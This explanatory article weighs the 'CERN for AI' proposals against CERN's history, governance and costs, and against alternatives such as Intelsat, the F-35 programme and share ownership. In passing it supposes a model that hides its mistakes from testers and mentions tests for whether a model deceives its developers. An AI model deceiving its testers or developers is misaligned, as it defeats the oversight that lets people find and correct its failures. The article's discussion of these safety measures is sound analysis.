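# Arguments against the CERN analogy for AI research and governance

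## What CERN is and what the proposals borrow from it

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed AI laboratory that several states would fund and govern together. It is modeled on CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Scientists, think tanks and politicians have called for an AI counterpart since 2017. Critics answer that CERN succeeded under conditions that AI lacks. For example, physicists had no product to sell, and no company was ahead of them. The strength of this objection depends on what a proposal borrows from CERN, which ranges from most of its governing rules to little more than its reputation.

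### Why twelve states shared one laboratory

Particle physicists study what matter is made of by colliding particles at high energies, and higher energies require bigger machines. A speaker at STFC (2026), the British council that runs large research facilities, called high-energy physics "a facilities driven science" and traced the growth of its machines from E. O. Lawrence's cyclotron at Berkeley, which a university could house, through national laboratories to CERN's Large Hadron Collider. After the Second World War, the most advanced machines cost more than a European university could afford, and soon more than a small state could.

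The founders worried about losing scientists as well as about cost, and a shared machine gave physicists a reason to stay. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, two AI researchers who campaign for a CERN for AI, stress that Europe's best scientists were leaving for the United States and that no European country could match either superpower alone.

The negotiations took nearly five years. Lew Kowarski, one of the physicists behind the plan, collected the main documents in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*. The first is a message from the French physicist Louis de Broglie to a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, passed a resolution in 1950, and an agreement in February 1952 set up a provisional council. Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal portal, lists the twelve states at the conference that approved the final treaty: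 Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1953 and came into force on 29 September 1954.

Konrad Seifert tells a less tidy story, which he describes as a patchwork of inferences. In his version, the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi did most of the persuading, and the United States backed the plan for strategic reasons. It expected a big European accelerator with no test reactors to revive European physics, tie in West Germany, and draw effort away from nuclear weapons. If that is right, the restriction to pure physics was partly a political choice, and the states could share a laboratory because they had agreed to leave out the dangerous part of nuclear research.

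### How CERN works

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a council of the member states decides policy, approves the research programme and adopts the budget. Each state has one vote and may send two delegates. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, one delegate by custom represents the government and the other represents the country's scientists. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, the budget needs two thirds of the states voting, and a new member needs the consent of every existing member.

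Each state has one vote but pays in proportion to its national income, averaged over three years. The director-general and the staff must not take instructions from any government.

Article II contains two further rules that matter for the comparison with AI. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The article also limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", so the founders never expected it to hold anything that a member would want to hide.

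The publication rule binds the laboratory but not its member states. Article III lets a state withhold any information it considers sensitive for its own security. Britain had tested an atomic bomb nine months before the treaty opened for signature, and the treaty did not oblige it to tell the other eleven states how to build one.

### How the model came to AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur, first publicly proposed a CERN for AI at a United Nations AI summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). He followed it that July with an op-ed in the *New York Times*. His worry then was that AI was progressing too slowly. The blog New Savanna (2017) summarised his argument: AI needed a new approach that combined learning from raw data with built-in models of how the world works, and university laboratories were too small to develop one.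 In the text reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, Marcus wrote that corporate laboratories had the money but spent it on narrow problems such as placing advertisements, and that their work was "unlikely to lead to major breakthroughs". He looked "with envy" at the physicists of CERN.

The forecast about corporate laboratories has not held up, and the case for a CERN for AI has changed as a result. By 2023 its advocates talked mostly about safety. Marcus repeated the call that April in a TED talk and in *The Economist*, adding a call for global governance of AI. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, argued for an international institution where researchers could do risky work in a controlled setting and without a profit motive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of a "CERN for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the best humans at essentially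 all economically relevant cognitive tasks).

In Brussels the motive was different again. CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories formerly called CLAIRE, has campaigned for years for a big European research centre, which its chair, Hoos, has described as a "beacon" for talent from all over the world. The press list on CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* page includes a critical letter to the *Financial Times* from June 2023, headlined "Talk of a Cern for AI is just rhetoric". In March 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science", one of several plans listed in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on Artificial Intelligence*.

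Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, took up the idea in her political guidelines of July 2024. That September the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published nine design principles for such a laboratory, including openness to like-minded countries outside the EU and a share of the benefits for participating governments and businesses. In February 2025 von der Leyen told a summit in Paris that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", although others had been asking for one since 2017.

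### Three different laboratories

The label now covers many different things. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use it, according to a reply written with the AI model Claude under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The projects range from testing models for safety to securing computing power for European industry. According to GCSP, the label leaves open whether to train the most advanced models, build socially useful applications or do basic research, and whether to do it in one building, in a network or through a common fund. Most proposals fit one of three versions.

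**Version (a) merges the leading firms' most advanced work into one project.** Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, in which many countries and companies would pool their resources so that the technology is secure, safe and in the global interest. Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, is "not totally sure" that this is the right plan. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a group that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a stricter variant in which one facility would carry out all frontier training runs, the weeks or months of computation that produce the most capable models. An inspection agency would monitor everyone else, and only countries that accepted verifiable limits could import large numbers of chips. According to the LessWrong reply, hardly anybody argues explicitly for version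 (a), because its advocates would have to openly call for a pause in AI development.

**Version (b) is a new public laboratory, usually European, that builds its own models.** The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, from early 2025, is the fullest plan. It proposes a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI that could one day advance the most capable systems in the world. The Centre estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years.

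The blueprint takes little from CERN beyond the pooling of money by states, ultimate control by those states, and a concentration of talent. Its research structure comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency, whose programme directors choose ambitious projects and pay outside teams to attempt them. Its legal form would be a "joint undertaking" under existing EU law, which would not require a new treaty. Private partners would contribute money, and the laboratory would earn more by licensing technology and renting out computing power. It would also guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy could run the model.

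On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched a plan for a laboratory of this general kind, the European Future AI Initiative. It combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will be non-profit, with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory is meant to work on frontier models and reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers.

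**Version (c) is a centre for safety research that builds no frontier models.** *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers a joint project of this sort among other institutions, and Chatham House has examined the idea at more length. Such a centre could produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for measuring harmful bias. It would need its own computing power. It would also need privileged access to companies' models, since it would probably not control the most capable ones itself.

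Even a single advocate's statements can fit different versions of the proposal. Hassabis said that a CERN for AGI would serve "international coordination on safety research", which sounds like version (c). But at Davos in January 2026 an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. He answered "I think so", and added that he had always hoped the field would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. That exchange, reproduced in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), sounds closer to version (a).

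### When a CERN is not a CERN

Hoos and Irgens want a CERN for AI and think that the Commission has not delivered one. They trace CERN's success to six features:

- An international treaty gives it legitimacy and stable finances.
- It is independent of industry, of any single country and of bodies such as the Commission, and it runs on public money alone.
- Scientific and political delegates share the seats on its council.
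- The treaty secures large budgets over decades.
- People, money and equipment are in one place.
- Scientists come for a time and then take what they have learned back home.

The second item needs a small correction. The states fund CERN, but its Convention also lets the director-general accept gifts, provided that no condition attached to them conflicts with the organisation's purposes.

The Commission has described two of its programmes as "akin to a CERN for AI". One is the AI gigafactories, a set of very large computing centres, and the other is AI for Science, which Hoos and Irgens call largely a bundle of research grants. They accuse the Commission of "playing with words", and by their own list they have a good case. The call that the EU opened on 30 July 2026 was for seven gigafactories rather than one laboratory (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*,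 2026). The research grants run for only a few years, so they don't provide a budget for decades. The new seven-state initiative comes closer, but it uses private money, which breaks the rule about public funding.

A government could address this complaint about form by copying CERN more closely. But most critics of the analogy doubt that even a perfect copy would work, because AI is a different kind of field.

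### The analogy as an argument

Advocates rarely spell out why CERN's success should carry over. In a course project from 2023, Darryl Wright complained that it was unclear whether the various proposals even relied on the same mechanism, and warned that the comparison could create a false sense of knowing how to build such an institution. Put as an argument, the analogy has four premises, each true enough of particle physics in 1954 and each supposed to hold for AI as well:

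1. The equipment is too dear for any one actor, so states gain by sharing it.
2. The results have little direct commercial or military value, so states give up little by sharing them.
3. No private rival leads the field, so a public laboratory can attract the best people and do the best work.
4. The aim is open knowledge, so publishing the results serves the purpose of the laboratory.

The conclusion is that a pooled laboratory would succeed in AI as CERN did in physics.

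A difference between CERN and a proposed AI laboratory is a disanalogy only if it weakens the argument for the laboratory. CERN's main machine is in a ring-shaped tunnel and an AI laboratory's would be in a data centre, but this doesn't affect the argument. Some differences even help the proposal. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked for a decade to design and build the Large Hadron Collider, while a laboratory can add AI chips one rack at a time, so Chatham House thinks an AI centre could grow much faster. It would be a disanalogy if publishing a result gave a member's best technology to its competitors, because that member would then have a reason to withhold its results, and the sharing that made CERN work would break down.

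Each of the main objections is aimed at one of the premises. Critics who compare the costs deny premise 1, those who point to AI's commercial and military value deny premise 2, and those who point out that private companies own the most advanced AI deny premise 3. Critics who object to a laboratory built to advance AI capabilities, or who fear the spread of dangerous knowledge, deny premise 4.

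## AI has commercial and military value that particle physics lacks

No member state could have made money or won a war by keeping CERN's 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson to itself. But a state with a better way of training AI models can sell better products or build better weapons until its rivals catch up. Critics who deny premise 2 argue that this difference would ruin the kind of sharing CERN depends on.

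### Why members would hold back

In a simple example with invented numbers, two states each make one discovery and decide whether to share it. A discovery is worth 5 points to any state that knows it, and in physics it has no other value. If both states share, each knows two discoveries and gets 10 points. A state that hides its discovery while the other shares also gets 10, so it gains nothing by hiding it.

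Now suppose the states are rivals. Each gains 3 extra points for a discovery that only it has, and loses 3 for a discovery that only the other has. A state's score then depends on both choices:

| | The other state shares | The other state hides |
|---|---|---|
| **It shares** | 10 | 2 |
| **It hides** | 13 | 5 |

Whatever the other state does, hiding pays better. So both hide and get 5, although both would have got 10 by sharing.

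Sharing would still be worthwhile in this example, and a treaty could in principle secure it. But the treaty would have to be much stricter than CERN's, which lets a member withhold anything it considers sensitive for its security. That exemption has little effect at CERN because few results in particle physics are sensitive. In AI, it could cover most of what the laboratory was set up to find. The members would also have to agree on who may join, who owns the results and who may use them for what, and a lot of money would depend on each answer.

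### Belfield's fighter jet

Haydn Belfield, who supports pooling, gives one of the clearest statements of the objection in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He argues that CERN, the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, could bring geopolitical adversaries together because their work has little military use. Frontier AI, he writes, is "arguably a vital strategic asset", and partners might steal it. He concludes that a joint project between the United States and China is "neither feasible nor desirable".

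The International Space Station fits this argument less well than CERN does, since rockets that carry astronauts use technology similar to that of missiles. But the partners built their own modules and flew their own rockets, so they could share the station without sharing their designs. That arrangement would be hard to copy in a laboratory whose main product is a single AI model.

Belfield's preferred precedent is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35 fighter jet. The United States leads it, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies including the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway share the cost. The partners belong to three tiers, which reflect how much each country pays, how much technology it receives, whether its companies can bid for subcontracts and how early it gets access.

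An AI project on this pattern would treat its members much less equally than CERN does. Belfield considers unanimous decisions, one vote per state, and votes weighted partly by money, and finds that each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expects the American government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who could complain or leave. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies.

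Belfield names access to the advanced chips needed to train and run frontier models as a key incentive for allies to pay for an American project. He also thinks the allies have bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips. Allies could slow down an American project by withholding such resources. However, Belfield doubts that East Asian allies could take this threat very far, because they rely on the United States for their defence.

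The F-35 is also an awkward model to recommend because, as Belfield acknowledges, the programme is notorious for running late and over budget. He ranks allied, private and purely national projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

### Intelsat, or how to share something profitable

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, so neither CERN nor the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, is the closest match. They propose Intelsat, the organisation that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites.

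Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each country expected to use the network. The United States made the most international telephone calls, so it started with 60.1% of the votes. New members would dilute that share, but together they could take no more than 17%. Forethought puts the guaranteed American minimum at 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American consent.

The allies had some power too. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes besides its own. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so it also needed some European support. So that Europe could not block decisions indefinitely, the extra share required for some of them, such as budgets, contracts and launches, fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The three non-European allies could then supply exactly the votes required.

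Members also had a reason to pay, because they earned a return on their capital and had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Their companies won contracts in proportion to each country's investment if their bids were competitive on price and quality. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

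In exchange for this quick start, the United States promised to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, it could hold no more than 40% of the votes, and the American company that had managed the system began to hand control to Intelsat itself. Forethought recognises that a government that expects its lead in AI to grow might refuse to make the same promise.

MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that Intelsat is a clearly better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project, and they leave open whether an international AGI project is a good idea at all. They also expect AGI to matter more to militaries than satellites did, which would make states less willing to share it.

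This last difference is serious because Intelsat never had to pool the military side of the technology. The armed forces set up separate classified satellite systems, and American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. A general-purpose AI model is harder to divide, since the same model might both draft contracts and pick out military targets. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that AI might one day monitor how people use a shared model and block military uses, but they call this far from certain. More practically, they suggest limiting full membership to a few close allies, such as the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

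Satellites also gave the United States an unusual reason to cooperate. A global telephone network is useless without ground stations in other countries, so the Americans needed foreign consent. An American company can train and run an AI model without asking anybody abroad, as long as it can get the chips. The analogy therefore relies on the allies' control over chip production to give the United States a similar reason to cooperate.

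### MacAskill's design for AGI

In January 2026 MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty, published in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He describes the draft as unfinished and its specifics as "almost certainly off-base", but it shows what a pooled laboratory might need if its product were very valuable.

The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The rest would be for later members, private investors and countries that agree not to train frontier models. Votes would be allocated by equity, but companies would get none. China could join, but not as a founder.

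With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five allies.

The members would also agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to train its models, and half of its data centres would be in the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

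MacAskill includes the kill switches and the divided weights in case the United States tries to take full control once it has AGI. CERN's members have never needed a similar safeguard against Switzerland seizing the collider. The voting rules might survive a determined negotiation, but it is less clear that a government would let eight others switch off its most powerful technology.

### A dispute over two forbidden uses

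The American government gave some indication of its attitude in 2026, when it refused much weaker limits from one of its suppliers. The AI company Anthropic allowed the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) to use its Claude models for work including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses".

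Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Anthropic on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he said that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. If Anthropic did not give way within three days, he would shut it out of defence work by designating it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make it supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the department made the designation.

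The department relied on two statutes for the designation, and the courts have so far disagreed about whether it was legal. On 27 August, the California court ruled the designation unlawful under one of them, partly because the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

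The designation alone is weak evidence that the department saw Claude as a danger. The California court pointed out that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately afterwards, and that the government was still discussing work with the company's newer model, Mythos. These facts are better evidence that the government wanted the technology and wanted to decide how to use it. In April, when the Washington court declined to suspend the designation, it said the case concerned "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

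A government that would not let a domestic company forbid two uses of its product is unlikely to let a pooled laboratory's council of foreign states forbid more, and CERN's rule against military work would forbid all military uses. This evidence is limited to one administration and a contract for a finished product. A state might accept a restriction from allies that it would reject from a contractor, if it got something it wanted in return. The United States did roughly that when it joined Intelsat.

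### CERN had a strategic purpose too

Governments pursued political aims through CERN, so its success can't be credited to keeping power politics out. John Krige's *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004) describes how the laboratory served American scientific and foreign policy aims as well as European ones. At a UNESCO meeting in Florence in 1950, the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a regional European laboratory. His model was Brookhaven, an American laboratory that had a research reactor as well as accelerators.

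Rabi did not support a reactor for Europe, although the French were promoting one. In *CERN's early history revisited*, Krige explains that a reactor would have kept West Germany out, while Rabi wanted to restore the respectability of West German physics. A laboratory with only accelerators could include West Germany. This supports Seifert's rougher account of the American motives. A review in Physics Today of Krige's book on the period adds that the Americans also wanted European science to be "decidedly Western-leaning".

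Krige's history shows that CERN had considerable strategic value, which refutes the claim that states can share a laboratory only if it has none. But CERN's value to the United States came from its existence and membership. Nobody needed to hide the results to get that benefit, so the incentive to cheat never arose. The history therefore does not refute a more careful version of the objection, which concerns the value of the results.

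The history also suggests a possible answer to the objection. CERN's founders left reactors to national programmes, and the founders of an AI laboratory could make a similar choice if they found a part of AI where countries would give up as little by sharing research as they do in particle physics.

### Which laboratories this rules out

Intelsat and the F-35 program show that states can pool technology with great commercial or military value, but to do so they gave up most of what makes CERN attractive as a model, including equal votes and open publication. The objection therefore succeeds against applying CERN's rules to frontier AI, but it does not rule out a partnership of allies with one dominant member.

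Leaving China out would weaken the case for version (a), the merger of all frontier work into one project. The merger's main attraction is that it could end the race to build more powerful models, but a major competitor would remain outside. Forethought notes that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but that a small group of allies is much more feasible.

Version (b), a European public laboratory, poses a smaller military problem because most of its likely members are already allies. Commercial interests are the bigger difficulty. If the laboratory licensed its technology, as the Centre for Future Generations proposes, its members would have to decide whose companies benefit. Intelsat's contract rule is a possible starting point because it rewarded investment without requiring anyone to buy from an uncompetitive supplier.

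Version (c), a centre for safety research, comes closest to a laboratory without a reactor. Belfield treats a "CERN for AI Safety" as a separate idea and does not direct his objection at it. States can even have an incentive to share safety research rather than hide it. If one state finds a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its developers, it is safer when its rivals use the test too. Belfield suggests that an allied project could show an adversary edited versions of its risk assessments and test results without giving up any advantage.

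Safety research is not always as harmless as particle physics. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly out of safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. A test of whether a model can help to build a biological weapon may produce results that are too dangerous to publish. A safety centre would also need access to the most capable models, which private companies own and governments increasingly treat as security assets.

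## Private ownership of the frontier and the difference in cost

No company was competing with CERN to find the next particle, but a public AI laboratory would start behind several companies that already have the best models and the engineers who built them. Private owners also have most of the AI supercomputers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, studied 500 of them and found that governments owned few compared with companies, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* Critics who deny premise 3 argue that a public laboratory would depend on the companies it was supposed to check or replace. Critics who compare the costs add that the laboratory could not afford to catch up.

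### Asking companies for their models

The most obvious problem for version (c), the safety centre that builds no frontier models, is that it would depend on the companies that own them. Ho and colleagues expect the centre to get models through agreements with these companies. The companies have good reason to hesitate, because the models are valuable and anyone who studies one closely might learn to copy it. Chatham House points out that researchers would also need to know about a model's training data and design, which companies prefer to keep secret. Several leading companies have promised to open their models to selected safety researchers, but Chatham House is unsure how much these voluntary promises will mean without legal backing.

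How much this matters depends on the research. Ho and colleagues think that researchers can develop safety tests through an API, which lets outsiders query a model without seeing its weights. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it, does require the weights, but it may not require the newest model. A safety centre could therefore do a lot with older models, or with models whose developers have published the weights. It would be blocked only when it needed the weights of the newest models, but new kinds of dangerous behaviour are likely to appear in those models first.

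The centre would also learn about problems late. Suppose a company notices in March that an unreleased model hides its mistakes from testers, and publishes the finding in September. The company has been open, but outside researchers have lost six months. Chatham House mentions that aerospace companies have to share information to meet safety requirements. A similar duty would shorten the delay in AI, but a government could impose it without building a laboratory.

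### Competing for researchers

Chatham House expects the delay to hurt recruitment, since some researchers will not want to work behind the frontier. Pay is also a difficulty, because few public employers could match the salaries that Anthropic and OpenAI can afford. Anthropic earns roughly $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

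Ho and colleagues are more hopeful, and think that an international project's reputation, computing power and access to models could attract researchers, including some who would not otherwise work on safety. But the project would have to secure the models and computing power first. Physicists come to CERN because it has a collider they can't find anywhere else, and an AI laboratory with weaker models and fewer chips than the leading companies would have no such attraction.

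If the laboratory did recruit well, it might take safety researchers away from the places that most need them. Ho and colleagues worry that people do better safety research when they work close to the systems they are trying to make safe, and that companies need this expertise in-house. They propose giving company researchers dual appointments or advisory roles at the laboratory. They also think the problem may shrink if safety practice becomes a routine job, separate from research and development.

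Dual appointments would also help with the delay, since some of the laboratory's staff would know what was happening inside the companies, but they would often be forbidden to tell their colleagues. Dual appointments would also give the companies influence over the laboratory, and Chatham House already fears that big technology firms could capture it. A council like CERN's would offer some protection, since the companies would have no vote. The original worry would be smaller if the laboratory recruited from other fields, for example by training physicists or mathematicians to do safety research, because those recruits would not be taken from the companies.

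### Testing models without building them

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models although it doesn't build any. A government can therefore get useful access without owning a frontier laboratory, so the access objection doesn't rule out version (c). Belfield describes an international network of such institutes, whose members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada, France, Germany and the EU's AI Office. If they can test the models and share the results, version (c) might be unnecessary, because a pooled laboratory would only duplicate their work.

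For testing, that seems right. Pooling makes more sense for research that is too expensive for one institute, such as training many experimental models to compare safety methods. A joint laboratory would also include countries that have no institute of their own. It might bargain better too, since a company would run a much greater risk of losing customers and provoking regulation by refusing twenty governments at once than by refusing one small country. Chatham House suggests that an international centre could broker access to several companies' models and compare them in ways that no single company could.

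CERN has shown what a public laboratory can offer a company. On 15 October 2026 it announced a signed statement of intent with Mistral, a French AI company, to develop AI models for science. They hope to train a single model on billions of simulated proton collisions. Physicists now use a chain of specialised algorithms to work out which particles produced the signals in a detector, and the new model could learn to do the whole job.

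Even CERN, the laboratory that inspired the proposals, went to a company, Mistral, for help training a large model. But CERN is contributing to the work rather than just buying a product. It has about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of collider data and the physicists who understand it, which Mistral could not easily get elsewhere. An AI safety laboratory would need something equally hard to replace, and it is less clear what that would be.

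### Buying shares instead

If companies are so far ahead, governments could buy into them rather than compete. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation while people and governments around the world buy their shares. In his main example, an American company sells shares that carry one, ten or a thousand votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares and receive part of the profits. The company could restrict the others to citizens of countries that accept a set of rules for responsible AI. The American government would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell.

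Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and regards that as its main strength. States would need years to negotiate a treaty for a CERN-style project, whereas company law already exists. Investors could supply the money, so taxpayers would not have to. The owners and staff of today's AI companies would have less reason to resist, since they would gain new investors rather than a publicly funded rival. Bostrom also doubts that an international laboratory could work as fast as a company.

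Bostrom is also sceptical that such a laboratory could end the race to build AGI. Companies and powerful states could continue their own projects, and he doubts that any version now feasible would be big enough to take a commanding lead. To end the race, the laboratory would need a binding agreement that nobody else may develop frontier models. He argues that states ready to sign that might also sign a similar agreement in favour of a widely owned company.

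Bostrom concedes that they might not be, because states could be more willing to give up their own projects for an international body than for an American firm. This is a large concession for version (a), since the point of merging all frontier work is to persuade rivals to stop. China would have to trust the American government to respect Chinese shares in the most powerful company in the world. Bostrom expects governments to be strongly tempted to seize such a company, and recommends spreading its data centres across several countries to make this harder.

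Shares also distribute votes according to money. Estonia pays 0.17% of the member states' contributions to CERN in 2026 and Germany pays 20.4%, according to CERN, yet each has one vote. In a company, Estonia's influence would depend on how many shares it could afford. Bostrom defends his model's fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates about 0.96 for a project owned by the United States alone and 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. These estimates favor share ownership over an American national project, but he gives no figure for a laboratory that many states govern together.

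The world has moved a little closer to his model since he wrote. Alphabet and Meta were already publicly traded, and Anthropic went public in November 2026. For a government that wants part of the profits, buying shares is much easier than founding a laboratory. A European government that worries about relying on American suppliers would gain little from this, because it would collect dividends but still rely on them. Ordinary shareholders also wouldn't get to examine a model's weights.

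### The bill in one currency

CERN spent 1.40 billion Swiss francs in 2025, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). At about $1.25 to the franc, that is $1.75 billion. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together they could spend $740 billion, which is equal to CERN's 2025 spending every 21 hours. Some of this money is not for AI, but capital spending also leaves out operating costs such as salaries and electricity, which CERN's figure includes.

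It is fairer to compare individual machines, and the closest counterpart in AI to the Large Hadron Collider is the data centre. The collider cost very roughly 5 billion Swiss francs to build, excluding its detectors and without adjusting for later inflation. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, which uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to run.

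The table compares CERN's costs with similar costs in AI. The annual cost of the proposed European laboratory is the €30–35 billion total in the Centre for Future Generations' plan, divided evenly across the plan's three years and converted at $1.15 to the euro.

| | Particle physics | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Building the main machine** | Large Hadron Collider: about $6 billion | One-gigawatt data centre: $38 billion |
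| **Yearly budget of a pooled laboratory** | CERN, state contributions for 2026: $1.6 billion | Proposed European laboratory: $11.5–13.4 billion |
| **Yearly spending of a leading organisation** | CERN, everything, 2025: $1.75 billion | Anthropic, computing only, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026: almost $40 billion |

Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic includes the computing power used to serve customers, which a research laboratory would not need. Still, the company spent only $433 million on computing in 2023. By late 2026 the proposed laboratory's full three-year budget would have paid for about one year of Anthropic's computing. The initial funding of the new European Future AI Initiative is about 3% of the price of a gigawatt data centre.

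### Why a training run costs less than its cluster

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive known training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of the run for OpenAI's GPT-4. This is far less than the cost of a $38 billion data centre because the estimates are amortised. They spread the price of the equipment over its useful life and count only the share for the time each run uses.

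Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year when the purchase price and the running costs are spread out in this way. If a run used the entire data centre for 90 days, its amortised cost would be

$8.5 billion × 90/365 ≈ $2.1 billion,

or about an eighteenth of what the data centre cost to build. If it used a quarter of the chips, it would cost about $0.5 billion.

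This low figure applies only if somebody pays for the rest of the data centre's life. A company can use the same chips to serve customers or train the next model. A laboratory that bought the data centre for one run and then left it idle would have spent $38 billion on that run. It could rent computing power instead, but it would depend on the owners of the chips.

AI equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete much faster than a collider. CERN first ran the Large Hadron Collider in 2008 and expects to start using an upgraded version around 2030. Epoch AI calculates that a gigawatt data centre would cost about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted seven years, but $13 billion if it lasted three. The members of an AI laboratory would therefore have to keep buying new machines.

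The final training run is also a small part of what AI companies spend on computing for research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that about 10% of it went on the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for things like experiments and training data. The share for final runs was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies.

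A public laboratory might save some of this money by following others, since companies at the frontier have already paid to find out what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Following others would also fit poorly with the aims of the laboratory's supporters, who want it to lead.

### Checking a forecast from 2024

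In a 2024 paper, Belfield forecasts that each generation of models will cost about ten times as much as the last. He names the generations after OpenAI's models, but only to mark these steps in cost.

| Belfield's label | Training run | Cluster | Approximate date of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | $0.1–1 billion | $1–10 billion | 2025 |
| **GPT-6** | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion | 2028 |

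The forecast looks accurate so far. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Epoch AI, which is within Belfield's range for the GPT-5 generation. The known costs also fit, but companies do not publish the cost of every model, so there may be more expensive runs that remain undisclosed.

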